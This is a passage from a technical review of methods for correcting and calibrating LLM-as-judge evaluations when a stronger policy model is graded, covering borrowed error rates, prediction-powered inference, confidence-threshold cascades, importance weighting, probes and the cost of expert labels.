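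Lee and colleagues tested their correction on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The researchers drew each model's labelled comparisons at random from the same data as the test comparisons, so the correction didn't depend on the judge's rates staying the same for a new policy.

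#### When borrowed rates reverse a comparison

Fiedler tested borrowed rates on real answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. Fiedler treated Qwen as the model already in use, with labelled answers, and Gemma as a new model without any. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
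|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with Qwen's rates made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The 95% confidence intervals after this correction lay entirely below zero, so a team would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Using each model's own rates avoided this but gave intervals more than 95 points wide.

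The error from borrowed rates has a simple form. If $t$ and $n$ are the borrowed rates and $t'$ and $n'$ are the judge's real rates on the new policy, the corrected pass rate is wrong by

$$\frac{p(t'-t)-(1-p)(n'-n)}{t+n-1}.$$

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the formula's estimate for Gemma is about 46 points too low. In the illustration with the strong policy, the main change is a lower true negative rate, which makes the estimate 29 points too high. Borrowed rates can therefore bias the comparison toward either the old policy or the new one.

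Fiedler's experiment shows that the assumption behind shared rates can fail even between models of about the same ability. It doesn't show the effect of strength, because Fiedler chose the two models for their similar performance.

Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's $J$ on the two models before sharing rates, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, $J$ didn't clearly differ between the models with either judge, yet with Mistral Large the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The comparison also requires labels for the new policy, which sharing rates was meant to avoid.

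### How many labels a judge can save

A team that has labelled some of the new policy's answers could ignore the judge and count how many are right. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected pass rate is more precise than this count. For a judge whose true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be at least 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

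A judge that misses most errors falls far short of this standard. Suppose a judge passes 98% of right answers but rejects only 17% of wrong ones. If the team labels 200 random answers from the strong policy and has the judge grade a very large number of others, the corrected pass rate has a standard error of about 10 points. Counting the right answers among the 200 gives a standard error of less than 3 points.

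Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to combine labels with verdicts. It starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample, $\bar y$, and adjusts it if the judge happened to accept more or fewer answers in that sample than overall:

$$\hat p=\bar y+\lambda\,(A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge is better. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the method uses almost only the labels. In Fiedler's biology test, a version called PPI++ put the right model ahead with both judges, but it overestimated the lead at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

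With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited verdicts, the share of labels that the judge saves is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

$$\rho^2=\frac{(t+n-1)^2\,p(1-p)}{A(1-A)}.$$

In the illustration, the judge saves 33% of the labels for the weak policy but only 8% for the strong one on the same questions. On harder questions, it saves about 6%.

Dorner and colleagues derive a general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*: a judge that is no more accurate than the policy can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose the policy gets a share $w$ of its answers wrong, with $w$ below one half, and the judge gives wrong verdicts equally often. The most useful judge of this kind rejects every wrong answer but also rejects the same number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken,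 and

$$\rho^2=\frac{1-2w}{2(1-w)}.$$

This is 0.375 when the policy is wrong 20% of the time. It rises toward one half as the policy improves but never reaches it. The judge in the illustration has slightly higher overall accuracy than the policy on the same questions, but it saves far less because it accepts most of the wrong answers.

### Testing an old map on the new policy

A team that already has a map from scores to quality can use new labels to check whether the map still works for a stronger policy. Landesberg and Narayan test whether the average difference between the labels and the map's predictions is zero, and they recommend using 50 to 200 labels. If the difference isn't zero, the team should fit a new map or stop quoting absolute scores for that policy. Adding the average difference to the estimate is simpler, but it corrects only the mean.

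With more labels, the test can detect smaller errors. For right-or-wrong labels, a single difference typically has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5, so 100 labels give a standard error of 4 to 5 points. With that many labels, the test would almost certainly detect both errors in the illustration, where the weak policy's map underestimates the strong policy by 18 points on the same questions and overestimates it by 19 on the harder ones. The team would need at least 500 labels to detect a 5-point error four times out of five.

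A judge can pass the test even when its scores are of little use for finding mistakes. If the strong policy got about 61% of its answers right, the two shifts in the illustration would cancel and the average difference would be zero. The map would also be roughly right for accepted answers alone. But the judge would still accept 83% of the policy's wrong answers.

Landesberg and Narayan also found that when GPT-4o-mini graded its own Python programs, the map overestimated their quality by 6.5 points on average. Developers can easily create this situation by accident. A map can correct some biases if it has the right inputs. In the main chat experiment, adding answer length as an input raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. But a team has to identify a bias before it can add the right input, and a new policy may bring out a different one.

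### Guarantees for confident verdicts

A team can also accept only the verdicts in which the judge's confidence is above a threshold, chosen so that few of those verdicts are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. The user chooses the largest acceptable error rate, such as 10%. The method then starts at a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it, using human-labelled comparisons to check the error rate at each step.

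The check uses a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. If 12 of 200 verdicts above the threshold are wrong, the observed rate is 6% and the upper estimate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 wrong verdicts, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper estimate is about 11%, so the method stops at the previous threshold.

Verdicts with confidence below the threshold go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They measured confidence by averaging over simulated annotators. On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4's ECE to 0.095, from 0.217 with plain token probabilities.

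The researchers tested the method on summaries of online posts, using 500 labelled comparisons and a target of 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The method reached the target in 91% of runs and gave a verdict on 56% of comparisons. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its own confidence was at least 0.9 covered 90% of comparisons but reached the target in only 42% of runs.

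Random splits put the same mix of policies into the calibration and test data, so this experiment doesn't test the guarantee on a stronger policy. The guarantee assumes that the new comparisons come from the same population as the labelled ones. Li and colleagues' style test suggests what can happen when the populations differ. If a team had chosen a threshold of 0.9 using pairs where the correct answer was more elaborate, JEV's error rate above that threshold would have been about five times as high on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate.

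If this happened, the judge might not send more cases to the next judge, because the extra mistakes would be among its confident verdicts. To test the method convincingly, the researchers would need to set the threshold on weaker policies' answers and then measure the error rate on a clearly stronger policy's answers. Even then, sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge helps only while one is available. Once the policy outperforms the last judge in the chain, people have to judge the doubtful cases.

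### Methods that need no new labels

A developer can't restore calibration from unlabelled answers without assuming something about how the new policy differs from the old one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves this with an extreme case in which a judge gives all of the new policy's answers the same score. The unlabelled data would look the same whether 25% or 75% of those answers were correct. Any method therefore has to return the same probability in both cases, and it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

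#### Estimating the new base rate

Some methods estimate the new base rate from the judge's scores on unlabelled answers and shift every probability to match. They assume that the distribution of scores for right answers, and the one for wrong answers, have not changed. When the audit simulated a pure base-rate change, such a correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real transfers between tasks, it made the raw scores worse on average and did harm in 49% of cases.

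Subtler errors break this assumption. In the illustration, the judge accepted 90% of the weak policy's correct answers, so under the old rates it would accept only 90% of even a perfect policy's answers. It accepts 95% of the strong policy's answers. The method would therefore estimate a base rate of 100% and conclude that every answer is correct, including the ones the judge rejected.

#### Reweighting old labels

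Importance weighting reuses the old policy's labelled answers but gives more weight to those the new policy is more likely than the old one to write. If the weights are exact, the weighted old answers give the same average error as the new ones, so a developer can use them to fit a map or choose a threshold. A statistical guarantee can use the same weights.

The method relies on two conditions. First, the same answer to the same question must have the same chance of being correct whichever policy wrote it, which is nearly always true if the weights take the full text into account. Second, the old policy must have written enough answers of the kind the new one writes. The second condition may fail when the new policy is stronger, because a weak policy may have produced hardly any long, consistent solutions with one early mistake, and weighting can't make up for examples missing from the data.

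The audit calculated its weights from the wording of the questions alone. In a simulation designed to need weighting, they worked almost perfectly. On real transfers they had no effect, and the Brier score was 0.362 with or without them. Questions from different tasks differed so much that a simple classifier could usually separate them completely. Such weights also wouldn't help with a new policy on the same questions, since the questions wouldn't have changed.

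Landesberg and Narayan calculated a weight for each answer from the probability that each policy assigned to it. Only 19% of the answers by Llama 3.3 70B fell within the range that covers 90% of the answers by the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Estimates based on the stabilised weights ranked pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Unreliable probabilities caused part of the failure. Even for a copy of the same model with a different random seed, the weights were far more uneven than they should have been.

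#### Detecting unfamiliar answers

A detector can warn a developer that the answers have changed, even if it can't correct the judge. LeVine and colleagues built one for their reward model by adapting a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Their detector separated translated summaries from the original English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is too low to tell reliably whether a single answer is unfamiliar, but averaging the detector's scores over many answers would help. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, 100 answers from each group would usually be enough to show that the two groups differ.

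The warning is useful only if unfamiliar answers are also the ones the judge grades badly. A stronger policy can write wrong answers that look like the good answers in the judge's training data, and the detector wouldn't flag them. It could also flag an unusual style that doesn't affect the judge's grading.

#### Probes

A developer needs labels to fit a probe on the judge's hidden states, but may not need new ones when the policy changes. Reusing the probe assumes that the judge's internal signs of a wrong verdict stay the same. Radharapu et al. and Gulati and Wunder applied probes to new data with mixed results, but neither tested a stronger policy.

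A probe may recover signs of uncertainty that are present in a judge's hidden states but missing from its output. But it can't detect a strong policy's mistake that leaves no trace in those states, and the errors that most need correction may be of this kind.

### Who can label a stronger policy's answers?

Every reliable check in this section needs correct labels for the new policy's outputs, which get harder to obtain as the policy improves. Experts took more than two and a half hours on average to label each olympiad solution in Hard2Verify. At that rate, 100 labels for a residual test would take over 250 hours, and the team would need new labels after every major policy change.

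Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 to supply the reference scores in their chat experiment. This is much cheaper, but it works only if the reference model can detect the new policy's mistakes. If it misses the same mistakes as the judge, its scores will agree with the judge's wrong verdicts.

Human graders can cause the same problem. In the illustration, the judge accepts 950 of every 1,000 answers from the strong policy, and 166 of those 950 are wrong. If the graders overlook 100 of the 166 mistakes, they will label 93% of the accepted answers as right, when only 83% are. A judge that is 93% confident in the answers it accepts would then look perfectly calibrated but be overconfident by ten points. More labels from the same graders wouldn't reveal the error.

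For some tasks, the labels don't depend on the ability of a grader. Developers can use an answer key to check solutions to mathematics problems that no available judge could solve, and unit tests to catch bugs that every reader missed, if the tests cover the right inputs. They can also insert known errors into correct solutions, although these may be easier to spot than the mistakes a strong policy makes on its own.

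Open-ended research, long proofs and professional advice often have no such check. A developer could calibrate the judge on mathematics and code and apply the same calibration map to these tasks, but this kind of transfer between tasks made Platt scaling harmful in a third of the audit's main cases. The alternative is to give experts more time, tools and second opinions, although they will then be able to label only a small sample.
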